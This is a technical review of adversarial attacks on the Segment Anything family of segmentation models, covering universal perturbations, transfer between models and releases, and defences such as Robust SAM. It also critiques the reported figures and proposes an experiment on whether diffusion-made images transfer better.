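Attacking the encoder requires neither a prompt nor a true mask, which is the main reason later attacks targeted it. But a large change in the embedding doesn't guarantee a large change in the mask, since the decoder may not use the features that changed.

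*DarkSAM* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2024) kept the decoder but merged SAM's masks for ten random prompts into one target that covers the main objects. Perturbations computed with boxes lowered SAM's mIoU for clicks by an average of 55 points across 16 pairings of training and test datasets, while perturbations computed with clicks lowered its mIoU for boxes by only 37. Using more than ten prompts weakened the attack, which the team attributes to redundant information in the merged masks.

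An attack on SAM 3 also has to account for text prompts. Wang and colleagues measured their attack by mask average precision (AP), a score out of 100 for how well a model finds and outlines each object. SAM 3 averaged 59.4 on clean pictures. A perturbation trained with one noun phrase per picture lowered this to 46.0, and one trained with four phrases lowered it to 18.7. Training with shuffled phrases that no longer matched the pictures still lowered AP to 27.7, and training with a grid of points instead of words gave about the same result. Much of the damage must therefore occur in image features that all prompts share, though matching phrases clearly add to it.

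AdvPCS, the attack in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, trains on the prompts that are hardest to defeat. For each object, a language model rewrites the noun phrase in several ways, and a program places points at the left, centre and right of the object and draws boxes of different sizes around it. The attacker keeps the text, point and box that produce the highest confidence scores in SAM 3, then lowers the presence score and the candidates' scores for all three. The table shows SAM 3's mIoU with a cap of 10/255, averaged over three datasets in the rows for points and boxes.

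| Prompt | Images, before | Images, after | Video, before | Video, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 87.5 | 0.1 | 68.5 | 0.0 |
| Point | 73.8 | 0.4 | 74.7 | 7.5 |
| Box | 87.6 | 5.4 | 83.9 | 35.3 |

The paper suggests that the attack affects text prompts most because they depend on high-level meaning. But the text row comes from SA-CO, the dataset used to train the perturbation, while the other rows come from datasets not used in training. The difference between points and boxes is easier to trust, and it also appears in the DarkSAM results. A box already shows much of where the object is. For a compact object, a mask that fills the box can have an IoU above 0.5.

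### From one image to another

To compute a universal perturbation, the attacker minimises the average overlap over a set of training pictures $x$, prompts $P$ and true masks $y$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,P,y}\,\mathrm{IoU}\big(\psi(\phi(x+\delta),\varphi(P)),\,y\big)$$

In practice, a smoother loss replaces the IoU. Zhou and colleagues trained each DarkSAM perturbation on only 100 images, capped it at 10/255, and tested it on 2,000 other images. With click prompts, SAM's mIoU on SA-1B images fell from 77.2 to 0.1. Perturbations also transferred between datasets, though how well depended on the training images. One trained on SA-1B lowered mIoU on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, from 62.8 to 0.9, while one trained only on street scenes lowered it to 22.2.

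#### SAM 2 and video

DarkSAM is much less effective against SAM 2 than against SAM. *Vanish into Thin Air* reports that on the video collections YouTube-VOS and MOSE, it reduced SAM's mIoU by 98% but SAM 2's by only 22%. The paper presents this gap as a failure to transfer from SAM to SAM 2, but the 22% is consistent with the scores in a later comparison, for which the team ran DarkSAM on SAM 2 itself. DarkSAM therefore seems poorly suited to SAM 2 even when the attacker has SAM 2's weights.

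According to the paper, SAM 2 is harder to attack because it can use its memory of earlier frames and prompts. In the paper's examples, altering a single frame in the middle of a video did little harm, but altering the frames before it noticeably damaged the current mask. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because DarkSAM also left SAM 2 with an mIoU of 53 to 64 on single frames, where the memory is empty. SAM 2's encoder or decoder must also be harder to attack.

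The same team's universal attack, UAP-SAM2, divides each training frame into 256 regions and puts a random prompt in each. It then searches for a perturbation that makes SAM 2 label object pixels as background, moves the frame's features away from their clean values and towards those of unrelated videos, and makes the features of successive altered frames as different as possible. The last of these is meant to fill SAM 2's memory with inconsistent frames.

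The UAP-SAM2 experiments used the smallest SAM 2 model and 100 videos of 15 frames, with a click as the prompt and the perturbation capped at 10/255. Without an attack, SAM 2's mIoU averaged more than 76. UAP-SAM2 lowered it to 37.0 on YouTube-VOS, 42.5 on DAVIS and 33.7 on MOSE, while the best of seven other attacks lowered it only to 42.6, 52.3 and 50.8. UAP-SAM2's lead shrank in most tests on single frames, where disrupting the memory brings no benefit. It was level with the best rival on DAVIS, and a rival lowered mIoU by eight points more on MOSE with box prompts. These results fall far short of DarkSAM's near-total success on SAM.

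#### SAM 3

The attack of Wang and colleagues, Universal Concept Disruption (UCD), solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255}\ 0.5\,L_{\text{score}}+0.15\,L_{\text{area}}+0.5\,L_{\text{overlap}}-D_{\text{feature}}$$

averaged over pictures and phrases. $L_{\text{score}}$ penalises the candidates' ten highest final scores. $L_{\text{area}}$ shrinks the three leading masks, and $L_{\text{overlap}}$ moves them away from the masks for the clean picture. $D_{\text{feature}}$ is the squared change in the encoder's features divided by their original squared size.

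The team trained the perturbation on 100 pictures, half from LVIS, a dataset with many object categories, and half from the SA-CO family. They then tested it on 100 pictures from each of five datasets, and AP fell from 59.4 to 18.7 overall. It fell from 75.9 to 21.2 on OpenImages and from 34.3 to 9.4 on PhraseCut, neither of which supplied training pictures. AP under attack was highest on LVIS, at 30.5, even though half the training pictures came from it, so there is no sign that the attack depends on seeing pictures from the datasets used in training. A second measure, which also penalises masks for concepts that aren't in the picture, fell from 50.3 to 20.5.

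A version of UCD that targeted only SAM 3's presence score left AP at 57.3, barely below the clean value, even though the presence score multiplies every candidate's score. Removing the term for encoder features weakened UCD more than removing any other term. GRAT, an older encoder attack adapted to produce a universal perturbation, reached an AP of 21.8 without using SAM 3's scoring. The terms designed for SAM 3 therefore lowered AP about three points further than GRAT did.

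The size of the cap mattered much more. At 4/255 AP was still 56.7, and at 16/255 it was 5.8.

The two studies of SAM 3 report very different results for UAP-SAM2, which both teams adapted as a baseline. It lowered AP only from 59.4 to 56.8 in Wang and colleagues' test, but lowered mIoU on images from 81.7 to 11.6 in the AdvPCS study. The perturbation cap, 8/255 in one study and 10/255 in the other, probably explains part of the difference, because UCD's own results change steeply around that level. The amount of training differed even more. Wang and colleagues made 200 updates, two for each picture, while the AdvPCS team went through 1,500 frames 15 times, which comes to 22,500 updates if each frame gets one per pass. UAP-SAM2 may have had so little effect in Wang and colleagues' test simply because 200 updates were too few. DarkSAM, UAP-SAM2 and AdvPCS also share a lead author, who would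 know how to get strong results from the earlier attack.

#### From still images to video

Wang and colleagues also added their image perturbation to the opening frames of 50 15-frame videos, using 200 video-phrase pairs, and scored SAM 3 only on the clean frames that followed. Altering the first frame lowered AP on the remaining 14 by 4.0 points, from 47.5 to 43.5. Altering the first 14 frames lowered AP on the last frame by 10.4 points, from 53.9 to 43.6.

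Some of the damage evidently persists in SAM 3's memory, but the model recovers most of its accuracy on the first clean frame. An attacker who can alter only part of a video therefore gains little. AdvPCS did far more damage to video because its perturbation was on the scored frames.

### From one model to another

The earliest evidence of transfer to SAM was weak. Zhang and colleagues computed a perturbation on a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet pictures, then gave the perturbed image to SAM. Some masks disappeared but many remained, and the team showed examples without measuring the effect. Theפattack may have transferred poorly because classification and segmentation depend on different features.

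Lu, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, studied transfer between promptable models. They wanted to stop people from cutting objects out of artworks and personal photographs, so their perturbation had to work on whatever model someone might use. They compared attacks that push an image's embedding away from its clean value with attacks that pull it towards the embedding of another image. On 100 images, pushing away changed the source model's features strongly but another model's hardly at all, while pulling towards a target changed both to a similar degree.

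Their own attack, UAD, makes its target from the photograph itself. A program warps patches of the picture by moving each pixel a short distance. It looks for a warp that changes the shapes a lot but gives an embedding that a capped perturbation can approach. The attacker then finds the noise $r$ that solves

$$\min_{\|r\|_\infty\le 8/255}\ d\big(\phi(x_{\text{warped}}),\phi(x+r)\big)-d\big(\phi(x),\phi(x+r)\big)$$

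where $d$ is the cosine distance. The finished picture has not been warped, but its embedding resembles that of a picture whose shapes are broken up.

Lu and colleagues computed every attack on the ViT-B version of SAM and tested it on the two larger versions and on FastSAM, which has a different architecture. The table gives mIoU over 98,875 masks from 1,000 SA-1B images.

| Attack | What it changes | ViT-B (source) | ViT-L | ViT-H | FastSAM |
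|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM, many clicks | Masks | 68.1 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 38.1 |
| TAP | Embedding, away from clean | 63.5 | 75.1 | 77.4 | 37.7 |
| AA | Embedding, towards another picture | 61.1 | 70.7 | 72.9 | 32.6 |
| UAD | Embedding, towards a warped copy | 51.5 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 28.8 |

Pulling towards a target beats pushing away by 2.4 points on the source model and by 4.4 to 5.0 points on the others, a modest advantage in transfer. FastSAM's low scores are hard to interpret because the comparison has no scores for clean pictures, and FastSAM may have started much lower. Lu and colleagues attribute the low scores to its training on only 2% of SA-1B.

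Even UAD left about three quarters of ViT-H's masks with an IoU of at least 0.5. Computing the perturbation on ViT-B and ViT-L together only lowered ViT-H's mIoU from 69.0 to 68.4. These three models share the same design and training data, so attacks ought to transfer between them relatively well.

Attacks appear to transfer much better between models that share weights. DarkSAM's perturbations transferred well to HQ-SAM and PerSAM, but both reuse SAM's image encoder unchanged, so any damage to the embedding carries over. *Vanish into Thin Air* reports success on Sam2long, which changes how SAM 2 uses its memory without retraining it. These results are useful to an attacker, since many products use SAM's published weights, but they are weak evidence that attacks transfer to separately trained models.

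The best result for transfer to a new release comes from Wang and colleagues, who applied the perturbation for SAM 3 to SAM 3.1 unchanged. Average AP fell from 45.8 to 13.7, a loss of 70%, compared with 68% on SAM 3, so the perturbation was at least as effective on SAM 3.1. On individual datasets, AP fell by 19 to 46 points. The AdvPCS study also reports transfer between SAM 3, SAM 3.1 and EfficientSAM3, a smaller model trained to imitate the SAM family.

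How much evidence this gives of transfer to unrelated models depends on how close SAM 3.1 is to SAM 3. If Meta started from SAM 3's weights, the result should be grouped with those for HQ-SAM and PerSAM. The experiment included no independently trained model of the same kind, so it can't show whether the perturbations transfer to unrelated models. But existing perturbations may well keep working when Meta updates a model in this way.

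### From SAM to models built on its encoder

Many developers fine-tune SAM's encoder on their own data, such as medical scans. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* whether someone with only the published SAM could attack such a model without knowing its task or training data. Developers usually train a new decoder, so an attack through SAM's own decoder makes little sense, and the encoder is the natural target.

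Further training changes the gradient that the attacker needs. Let $A_i$ be the derivative of layer $i$ in SAM's encoder, and $H_i$ the change that the new training makes to it. The attacker computes the left-hand gradient but needs the right-hand one:

$$\nabla L\prod_{i=1}^{m}A_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad\nabla L\prod_{i=1}^{m}(A_i+H_i)$$

Small changes in many layers compound in the product. The attacker doesn't know $H_i$, so Xia and colleagues add random multiples of the changes in earlier layers to the change in the final embedding, and maximise the size of the sum. This favours perturbations that still work when the layers behave slightly differently. They also start from a universal perturbation that they trained on 20,000 pictures.

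With a cap of 10/255, this attack reduced the Dice score of a medical version of SAM on CT scans from 81.9 to 5.2, while a standard encoder attack reduced it to 40.8. Adding only the random terms to the standard attack gave a score of 6.3, and adding only the universal start gave 37.5, so nearly all the gain on scans comes from the random terms. On photographs of camouflaged objects, the standard attack was already almost as strong as the new one. The encoder had needed to change less for these images because they resemble the photographs Meta trained SAM on.

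#### VeSCA

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, look for a whole region of damaging perturbations instead of one. Their attack, VeSCA, is also limited to a change of 10 levels out of 255 and uses only SAM's encoder. It begins with

$$\max_{\delta}\ \|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_1-\|\phi(x+\delta)-\bar{\phi}\|_1$$

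where $\bar\phi$ is the mean embedding of 40 random pictures from SA-1B. The perturbation thus pushes the embedding away from that of the clean picture and towards what is typical of SAM's training data.

From this starting point, the attacker finds four altered pictures $x_1,\dots,x_4$ that all disturb the encoder and lie far apart. The search also requires mixtures of them to do damage:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=\sum_{m=1}^{4}\omega_m x_m,\qquad \omega_m\ge 0,\quad \sum_{m=1}^{4}\omega_m=1$$

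VeSCA builds four such sets, three of them starting from a copy of the picture with its patches rotated and rearranged. It then draws the final image at random from these sets. The idea is that an image from the middle of a large region of damaging images is more likely to work against a related model too.

The table shows how the adversarial images affect four systems built on SAM. A stronger attack gives a higher shadow error and lower scores in the other rows. The score for camouflaged objects, which is at most 1, measures how well the predicted shape matches the true one.

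| System and measure | Clean | Attack-SAM | Standard encoder attack | Xia and colleagues | VeSCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadows, balanced error (%) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 13.2 |
| Camouflaged objects, shape score | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Roads in satellite images, recall (%) | 67.9 | 47.1 | 34.1 | 23.0 | 20.0 |
| Grounded SAM, average precision | 51.3 | 46.4 | 42.1 | 32.8 | 28.9 |

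Attack-SAM, which uses SAM's predicted masks to craft its attack, is the weakest attack in every row. Qin and colleagues conclude that attacks on the full SAM model overfit to that model. The result strongly supports attacking the encoder.

VeSCA's advertised 12.7% lead over the earlier attack is a relative figure. The absolute difference is three points, with road recall falling from 23.0 to 20.0. The comparison also leaves out combinations of attacks. Xia and colleagues had combined theirs with another method and reached a shadow error of 34.0 with the same type of model and dataset, far above VeSCA's 13.2. Even at 34.0, the shadow detector still partly works, since a model that never marks any shadow has a balanced error of 50%.

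Grounded SAM is also an easier target than the others because it performs a new task with SAM's existing weights, by passing boxes from a detector to SAM.

### Whether diffusion images should transfer better

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether adversarial images made with diffusion models for one version of SAM also work against another. Li and colleagues, who made the ASAM images to attack the ViT-B version, could have tested the same images on the larger versions.

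There is reason to expect natural-looking adversarial images to transfer well between models. An encoder responds to every pattern of pixels, including patterns that never occur in photographs. Nothing in training makes two encoders respond alike to those patterns, so noise that exploits one may not affect the other. But both encoders have learned from real textures, shadows and shapes and should represent them in similar ways, so a change that stays close to real images should have similar effects on both.

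Lu and colleagues use this argument to explain why pulling an embedding towards a picture works better than pushing it away. VeSCA's results are consistent with it. In an ablation on shadows, pulling the starting point towards the mean of 40 SA-1B pictures raised the error from 6.0 to 11.5. But in both studies, only the target embedding comes from real pictures. The altered pictures contain ordinary capped noise, so neither experiment shows that natural-looking pixels help.

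The counter-argument is that an attacker's search can select changes that fool only the model it runs against. Models can agree about a natural change because they all handle it correctly. A search against ViT-B skips those changes and keeps the ones ViT-B gets wrong, which other models may not. More rounds of search make this worse. UAD overfits in this way despite its natural target. When Lu and colleagues computed the attack on ViT-L, it lowered ViT-L's mIoU to 55.4, but attacks computed on ViT-H and ViT-B lowered it only to 63.9 and 66.1.

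Earlier work found that SAM relies on texture more than shape, so DarkSAM changes fine texture and keeps the coarse structure. A diffusion model may lose some of the effect that noise has on SAM, because it smooths away unnatural fine detail and so has fewer ways to change texture.

Results from other models don't settle whether realism improves transfer. On classifiers, diffusion attacks led the best pixel noise by 17 points in one comparison and by less than two in another. The LiDAR experiment by Bouras and colleagues is more informative when transfer is measured as the share of the source network's relative drop in mIoU that carried over. That share was 86% for guidance at $s=6$ and only 41% for SegPGD at its smallest cap, but it was 85% for single-step FGSM noise at 0.016, which doesn't look natural. Guidance's advantage over SegPGD may therefore come from less overfitting to the source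 rather than from realism.

An experiment on SAM could separate these explanations by matching attacks on the damage they do to the source. The experimenter would take the same 1,000 photographs and attack ViT-B with a diffusion model, with many-step noise and with single-step noise, using the same loss on the embedding. They would adjust the strengths until all three lowered ViT-B's IoU by the same amount, and then measure

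$$R=\frac{C_t-A_t}{C_s-A_s}$$

Here $C$ is the mean IoU on control images and $A$ is the mean IoU on attacked images, for the source model $s$ and another model $t$. The controls for the diffusion images would be the same photographs regenerated without an attack. If both models score 0.90 on the controls, and the attack lowers the source to 0.50 and the other model to 0.70, then $R$ is 0.5.

The other models tested should include SAM's ViT-H version, SAM 2, SAM 3 and at least one promptable model that shares neither weights nor training data with SAM. People would have to redraw the outlines on the altered pictures. If the generator had moved an object, scoring against the old outline would lower every model's score, which would look like excellent transfer. An object that had faded into its background would have the same effect, so the experimenter should leave out pictures on which people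 can't agree about the object's edge.

If the argument from natural images is right, $R$ should be higher for the diffusion images than for single-step or many-step noise, especially on the unrelated model. If single-step noise does equally well, realism isn't what matters. Repeating the diffusion attack with 5, 10, 20 and 40 rounds would test for overfitting, which would show up as the source model's IoU continuing to fall while the other models' IoU levelled off. Another useful test would be to run the many-step noise images through the generator without further search. If that alone raised $R$, the benefit would come from smoothing the noise, and an attacker could get it without searching in the latent.

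## Retraining experiments as a defence

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a model harder to attack. Developers attack the model throughout training and teach it to give the right answer on the attacked pictures. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, give a goal for segmentation that amounts to

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[L_\theta(x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

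Here $L_\theta(x,y)$ is the model's loss on a picture $x$ with correct mask $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training pictures. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the change $\delta$ to each picture, within the cap $\epsilon$, that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimum represents the developer, who looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low on both the clean picture and its worst version. $\lambda$ sets how much the attacked pictures count. Because the worst change depends on the weights, the developer has to search for it again after every update, usually with a few steps of PGD.

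Retraining a model on adversarial images usually lowers its accuracy on clean pictures. On PASCAL VOC, an ordinary DeepLabv3 model had a clean mIoU of 76.2, which 20 steps of PGD lowered to 5.5. After training on seven-step PGD images, the model scored 25.1 under attack but only 65.8 on clean pictures. The clean score fell less than half as much when the training images came from Song and colleagues' own attack, which starts with pixels the model is unsure about and spreads to the others. That model scored 26.6 under attack and 71.5 on clean pictures.

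Even the retrained models' scores probably overstate their robustness. The PGD-trained model scored 38.0 against ten steps of PGD and 25.1 against 20, so its score was still falling quickly when the attack stopped. If the step size was 0.001, as the listed settings suggest, 20 steps can move a colour value only about 5/255 from its starting point, less than the permitted 8/255.

Computation is a serious obstacle to retraining SAM this way. With seven PGD steps, each update needs nine forward and backward passes through SAM's large encoder, where ordinary training needs one. Seven passes create the attacked picture, and the other two train on the attacked and clean pictures. The attacker can also choose the prompt for which the change works best, so the search should cover clicks and boxes as well as pixels. Few developers can repeat Meta's training on 11 million pictures. If they train all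 the weights on a few thousand instead, SAM may lose much of what it had learned (catastrophic forgetting).

### Robust SAM

*Robust SAM* tried to avoid both problems by training only 512 parameters. This first required an attack that worked with both click and box prompts, because noise computed for one often failed with the other.

SAM's embedding has 256 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the picture. The team set one channel at a time to zero and measured how much the mask changed, first with a click and then with a box. They listed the five most influential channels for each prompt and kept the set $C$ of channels on both lists. If clicks depend most on channels 4, 19, 77, 130 and 201, and boxes on 19, 52, 77, 201 and 240, the attack targets 19, 77 and 201. It then looks for noise that turns these channels into their own negatives:

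$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{i\in C}\|\phi_i(x+\delta)+\phi_i(x)\|^2$$

Here $\phi_i$ is channel $i$ of the embedding. The update rule printed in the paper adds the gradient of this quantity, which would increase it, so anyone rebuilding the attack should check the sign.

The team counted an attack as successful only if the masks from before and after the attack had an IoU below 0.5 for both prompts. With 20 steps and a cap of 16/255, the cross-prompt attack succeeded on 60.2% of COCO pictures, 62.9% of VOC pictures and 75.6% of SA-1B pictures. An attack computed with boxes alone succeeded on 35.7%, 44.4% and 44.5%. The cross-prompt attack's lead was much smaller at 8/255, where it succeeded on 36.2% of SA-1B pictures and the box-only attack succeeded on 33.4%. Against SAM 2, the cross-prompt attack succeeded on 33% to 37% of pictures at 16/255.

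#### Changing 512 numbers

SAM's encoder ends in convolutional layers, which mix the channels before the decoder receives them. The team rewrote each layer's weights $W$ by singular value decomposition:

$$W=UPV^{T}=\sum_i p_i\,u_i v_i^{T}$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern in the layer's input, $u_i$ is the pattern the layer produces in response, and the singular value $p_i$ is the strength of that response. The team froze the patterns and trained only the strengths.

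A small matrix shows what this can do. Take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=4\cdot\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+2\cdot\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Its singular values are 4, for inputs whose two numbers are equal, and 2, for inputs whose two numbers are opposite. A clean input of (2, 2) gives (8, 8). Suppose an attack adds (0.5, −0.5). The output becomes (9, 7). If training lowers the second singular value from 2 to 0.5, the matrix changes to

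$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}2.25&1.75\\1.75&2.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The clean input still gives (8, 8), but the attacked input now gives (8.25, 7.75), so three quarters of the disturbance is gone. All four weights have changed, although training adjusted only one number.

In the same example, the new layer also makes the edges of objects in clean pictures fainter. An edge might appear as the difference between the two numbers in the input (3, 1), which the old layer turned into (10, 6) and the new one turns into (8.5, 7.5). The attacker can also switch to the other pattern and add (0.5, 0.5), which still shifts the output by (2, 2) because the first singular value is still 4.

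#### Scores on clean and attacked pictures

The team trained on attacked VOC pictures and compared their method with four ways of adapting SAM that other researchers had designed for different purposes. MedSAM's method retrains nearly all of SAM, while the other three train a small number of parameters and freeze the rest. The table gives mIoU, and "attacked" means the cross-prompt attack at 16/255.

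| Method | Numbers trained | VOC clean, click | VOC clean, box | VOC attacked | SA-1B clean, box | SA-1B attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAM | 0 | 53.5 | 87.1 | 6.4 | 94.0 | 8.1 |
| MedSAM's method | 93.7 million | 23.4 | 38.2 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 11.8 |
| SAM-Adapter | 351,500 | 62.7 | 57.9 | 25.3 | 49.4 | 16.9 |
| SAM-LoRA | 144,000 | 66.5 | 63.4 | 27.0 | 58.0 | 31.9 |
| SAM-COBOT | 1,300 | 68.6 | 61.1 | 30.4 | 59.4 | 34.8 |
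| Robust SAM | 512 | 71.3 | 80.9 | 35.0 | 74.0 | 36.0 |

Robust SAM has the best score of the retrained models in every column. It also raised the score under attack from 5.9 to 29.6 on COCO and from 7.5 to 37.9 on the video collection DAVIS, neither of which was used for training. However, SAM-LoRA scored higher on SA-1B against noise computed for only one kind of prompt.

With box prompts, Robust SAM still scores much lower on clean pictures, losing 6.2 points on VOC and 20 on SA-1B. The paper leaves unclear whether the scores on attacked pictures also apply to box prompts. If they do, the defence raises the average score only when more than about 18% of VOC pictures, or 42% of SA-1B pictures, have been attacked.

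With clicks, clean accuracy on VOC rose by almost 18 points, which probably has little to do with attacks. A click often doesn't show whether the user wants a whole object or only part of it, but VOC's masks always cover whole objects. A model trained on VOC can learn to select the whole object, which improves its accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Some of the apparent robustness to attacks on clicks may therefore come from better guesses about what the user meant.

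On SA-1B, the model retrained with MedSAM's method scored 3.9 on clean pictures with clicks and 8.6 with boxes, but 24.0 on pictures with noise computed for clicks. This is stranger, because attacked pictures should be harder than clean ones, whatever the prompt. The model may have specialised in pictures with this noise, or even learned to infer the object's position from it, since the attack used a mask to compute the noise. Such a skill would not help against a different attack.

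The training procedure makes this more likely. The team seems to have made the attacked pictures once, then trained on them for 500 epochs. Under the formula for adversarial training, the developer instead searches for new perturbations as the weights change. The paper also doesn't mention recomputing the test attacks against the retrained models. If the team made the test pictures by attacking the original SAM, the scores measure how well Robust SAM handles noise made for another set of weights, which is a much easier task.

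Training only 512 numbers was also only about 3.5 times as fast as training all of SAM, at 11.5 pictures per second against 3.3. Recomputing the attacks during training would shrink this gain further, because every attack step has to pass through the whole encoder no matter how few numbers are being trained.

#### The defence under a fresh attack

A later test on SAM 2 did recompute the attack after retraining. *Distractors are the Real Enemy* rebuilt the defence on the large version of SAM 2.1, training singular values in the encoder's final block for 15 epochs on cross-prompt attacks against 5,000 videos. It then computed its own attack, which makes SAM 2 lose the object it is tracking or follow a similar one nearby, directly against the retrained model.

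Tracking quality is the average overlap between the box around SAM 2's mask and the true box. The attack lowered it from 0.836 to 0.420 on the ordinary model. The defended model scored 0.515 under the same attack, recovering about 23% of the loss. When the attacker altered only the first frame, the defence raised quality from 0.076 to 0.129, a recovery of 7%. Adding a second defence, which gives less weight to SAM 2's low-confidence memories, raised the two defended scores to 0.532 and 0.133.

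These figures are a better guide than the original ones to what an attacker with the model's weights could do. But the test changed the type of attack as well as recomputing it, so the modest recovery may partly reflect training on a different type of attack from the one tested. The experimenters also give no score on clean images for the defended model, so we don't know how much performance ordinary users of SAM 2 would lose.

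### Other ways of retraining SAM

The *Robust SAM* results suggest that changing fewer weights is safer. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) found nearly the opposite for two medical versions of SAM, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D. It compared five ways of fine-tuning them under 19 kinds of noise, blur and scanning artefacts. Full fine-tuning had the best IoU on clean images, between 0.89 and 0.91, and still performed well on degraded ones. Performance dropped the most with LoRA, the method behind SAM-LoRA.

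The two experiments differ in the purpose of the training and the type of disturbance, among other things, but the learning rate may matter as much as either. It was 0.001 in *Robust SAM* and 0.0001 in *MedFM-Robust*, and 0.001 is high for retraining an entire vision transformer. If the *Robust SAM* team used the same rate for every method, the collapse of the fully retrained model may be due more to that rate than to the number of weights retrained. A fair comparison would tune the rate separately for each method.

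Much of the other work on robust versions of SAM addresses accidental image damage rather than deliberate attacks. *RobustMedSAM* (2026) adapts SAM to medical images with noise, blur or compression artefacts, and an earlier project, RobustSAM, does the same for everyday photographs. Such training is useful in a hospital, but random damage rarely alters an image in the way that harms a model most, which is what an attacker searches for.

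*Attack for Defense* (2025) trains one agent to choose harmful clicks for SAM and another to remove them. This helps against bad prompts, but can't restore an embedding that an altered image has corrupted.

*ForensicsSAM* (2025) is closer to a defence against adversarial images. It uses SAM's encoder to find forged regions, and adds a detector that first classifies the picture as adversarial or clean. Extra trained modules in the encoder, called adversary experts, then help to correct the features. This could avoid Robust SAM's constant loss of performance on clean pictures, provided that the modules stay inactive on them. The detector is the weak point, because it may miss a natural-looking adversarial picture and so never activate the correction.

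There seems to be no published retraining defence for SAM 3. The nearest test, in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, deleted a growing share of the model's weights instead of retraining them. Deleting 60% of the weights lowered the clean mIoU from about 70 to below 5, and the score under attack stayed near zero throughout.

### Diffusion attacks on hardened classifiers

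All these defences train against noise of limited size or ordinary image damage, and diffusion attacks produce neither. Adversarial training gives a model no examples of larger changes that still look natural, so any protection against them would be a side effect. No published experiment appears to test this on a hardened version of SAM, and the evidence comes from classifiers.

*Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a diffusion attack called HAM, which adjusts the latent at each of the last 12 denoising steps. The team used ResNet-50 to create adversarial images with HAM and six earlier attacks, then tested the images on other classifiers. These included the ordinary Inception-v3 and three adversarially trained versions of it, which allows a comparison within the same architecture. The table gives the percentage of images that each model mislabelled,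 with the three adversarially trained versions averaged.

| Attack | Type | Ordinary Inception-v3 | Hardened Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | Capped noise | 70.7 | 21.5 |
| TIM | Capped noise | 46.0 | 36.2 |
| NCF | Colour | 33.4 | 36.4 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 63.4 | 63.8 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 65.7 | 61.8 |
| HAM | Diffusion | 69.5 | 67.2 |

Adversarial training almost completely stopped DIM, since the ordinary model mislabels 19.5% of pictures even without an attack. The training hardly affected the diffusion attacks. On a fourth hardened model with a larger architecture, HAM succeeded on 60.5% of pictures and DIM on 9.7%.

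Chen and colleagues tested DiffAttack on the same four hardened models, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and accuracy fell to 46.0%, 43.8%, 43.1% and 58.3%. For comparison, they removed the diffusion model and searched over pixels instead of the latent, capping changes at 16/255. Accuracy under the diffusion version was only 8 points lower than under the pixel version for undefended classifiers, but 21 points lower for hardened ones (46.9% compared with 68.0%), so hardening had evidently blocked something specific to pixel noise.

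DiffAttack's success against the hardened models may not come from escaping the cap, since PI-FGSM, a capped attack that spreads its noise over patches, did almost as well. The models' average accuracy was 48.5% against PI-FGSM and 47.8% against DiffAttack. PI-FGSM's noise is much easier to see, but it stays within the same 16/255 limit as the attacks that failed. The hardened models may resist only fine-grained noise and fail against anything coarser, whether or not it looks natural.

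These four models are also old, and their developers trained them on single-step noise, which gives much weaker protection than PGD. The hardened ResNet-50 in the SCOOTER study was harder to fool. DiffAttack and ACA succeeded against it less than half the time, though both fool ordinary classifiers about nine times in ten when they have the weights. Stronger adversarial training therefore seems to roughly halve the success of diffusion attacks. It doesn't protect against every kind of unrestricted change, since the colour attack NCF still nearly always worked.

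A hardened SAM would probably show a similar pattern. Robust SAM works by weakening the encoder's response to some patterns. Capped noise can rely on patterns that are rare in photographs, so weakening the response to them has little effect on clean accuracy. A diffusion attack changes texture, light and shape, which SAM needs to find objects, so training can't suppress its response to them without losing clean accuracy. This prediction is based on how the method works and needs an experiment to confirm it.

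Keeping the retrained weights secret wouldn't solve the problem either. The diffusion images in the HAM experiments fooled hardened models whose weights the attack never used. *Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (Wang, 2026) describes an attack that needs only a yes-or-no answer from its target, and a SAM service gives an attacker more information than that because it returns a whole mask.

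### Training on natural adversarial images

If training on capped noise protects mainly against capped noise, the obvious remedy is to train on diffusion images. Li, Xiao and Tang (2024) did so with ASAM and raised SAM's mIoU on ordinary pictures by 1.3 points. They did not attack the retrained model, so whether it also became more robust is unknown.

The two are easy to confuse because an attacked score can rise for either reason. Let $C$ and $A$ be SAM's mIoU on clean and attacked pictures, and $C'$ and $A'$ the same scores after retraining, with a new attack computed on the new weights. The reduction in damage is

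$$R=(C-A)-(C'-A')$$

If $C$ rises from 80 to 84 and $A$ from 40 to 44, $R$ is zero because the attack still lowers the score by 40 points. A high $R$ doesn't prove that a defence works, since a model that scores poorly on clean pictures can't lose many points under attack. On VOC with boxes, MedSAM's method would have an $R$ of 51 if the attacked scores were for boxes, although its attacked mIoU was only 8.7. A useful defence has to raise $A'$ more than $C'$ and keep $C'$ high.

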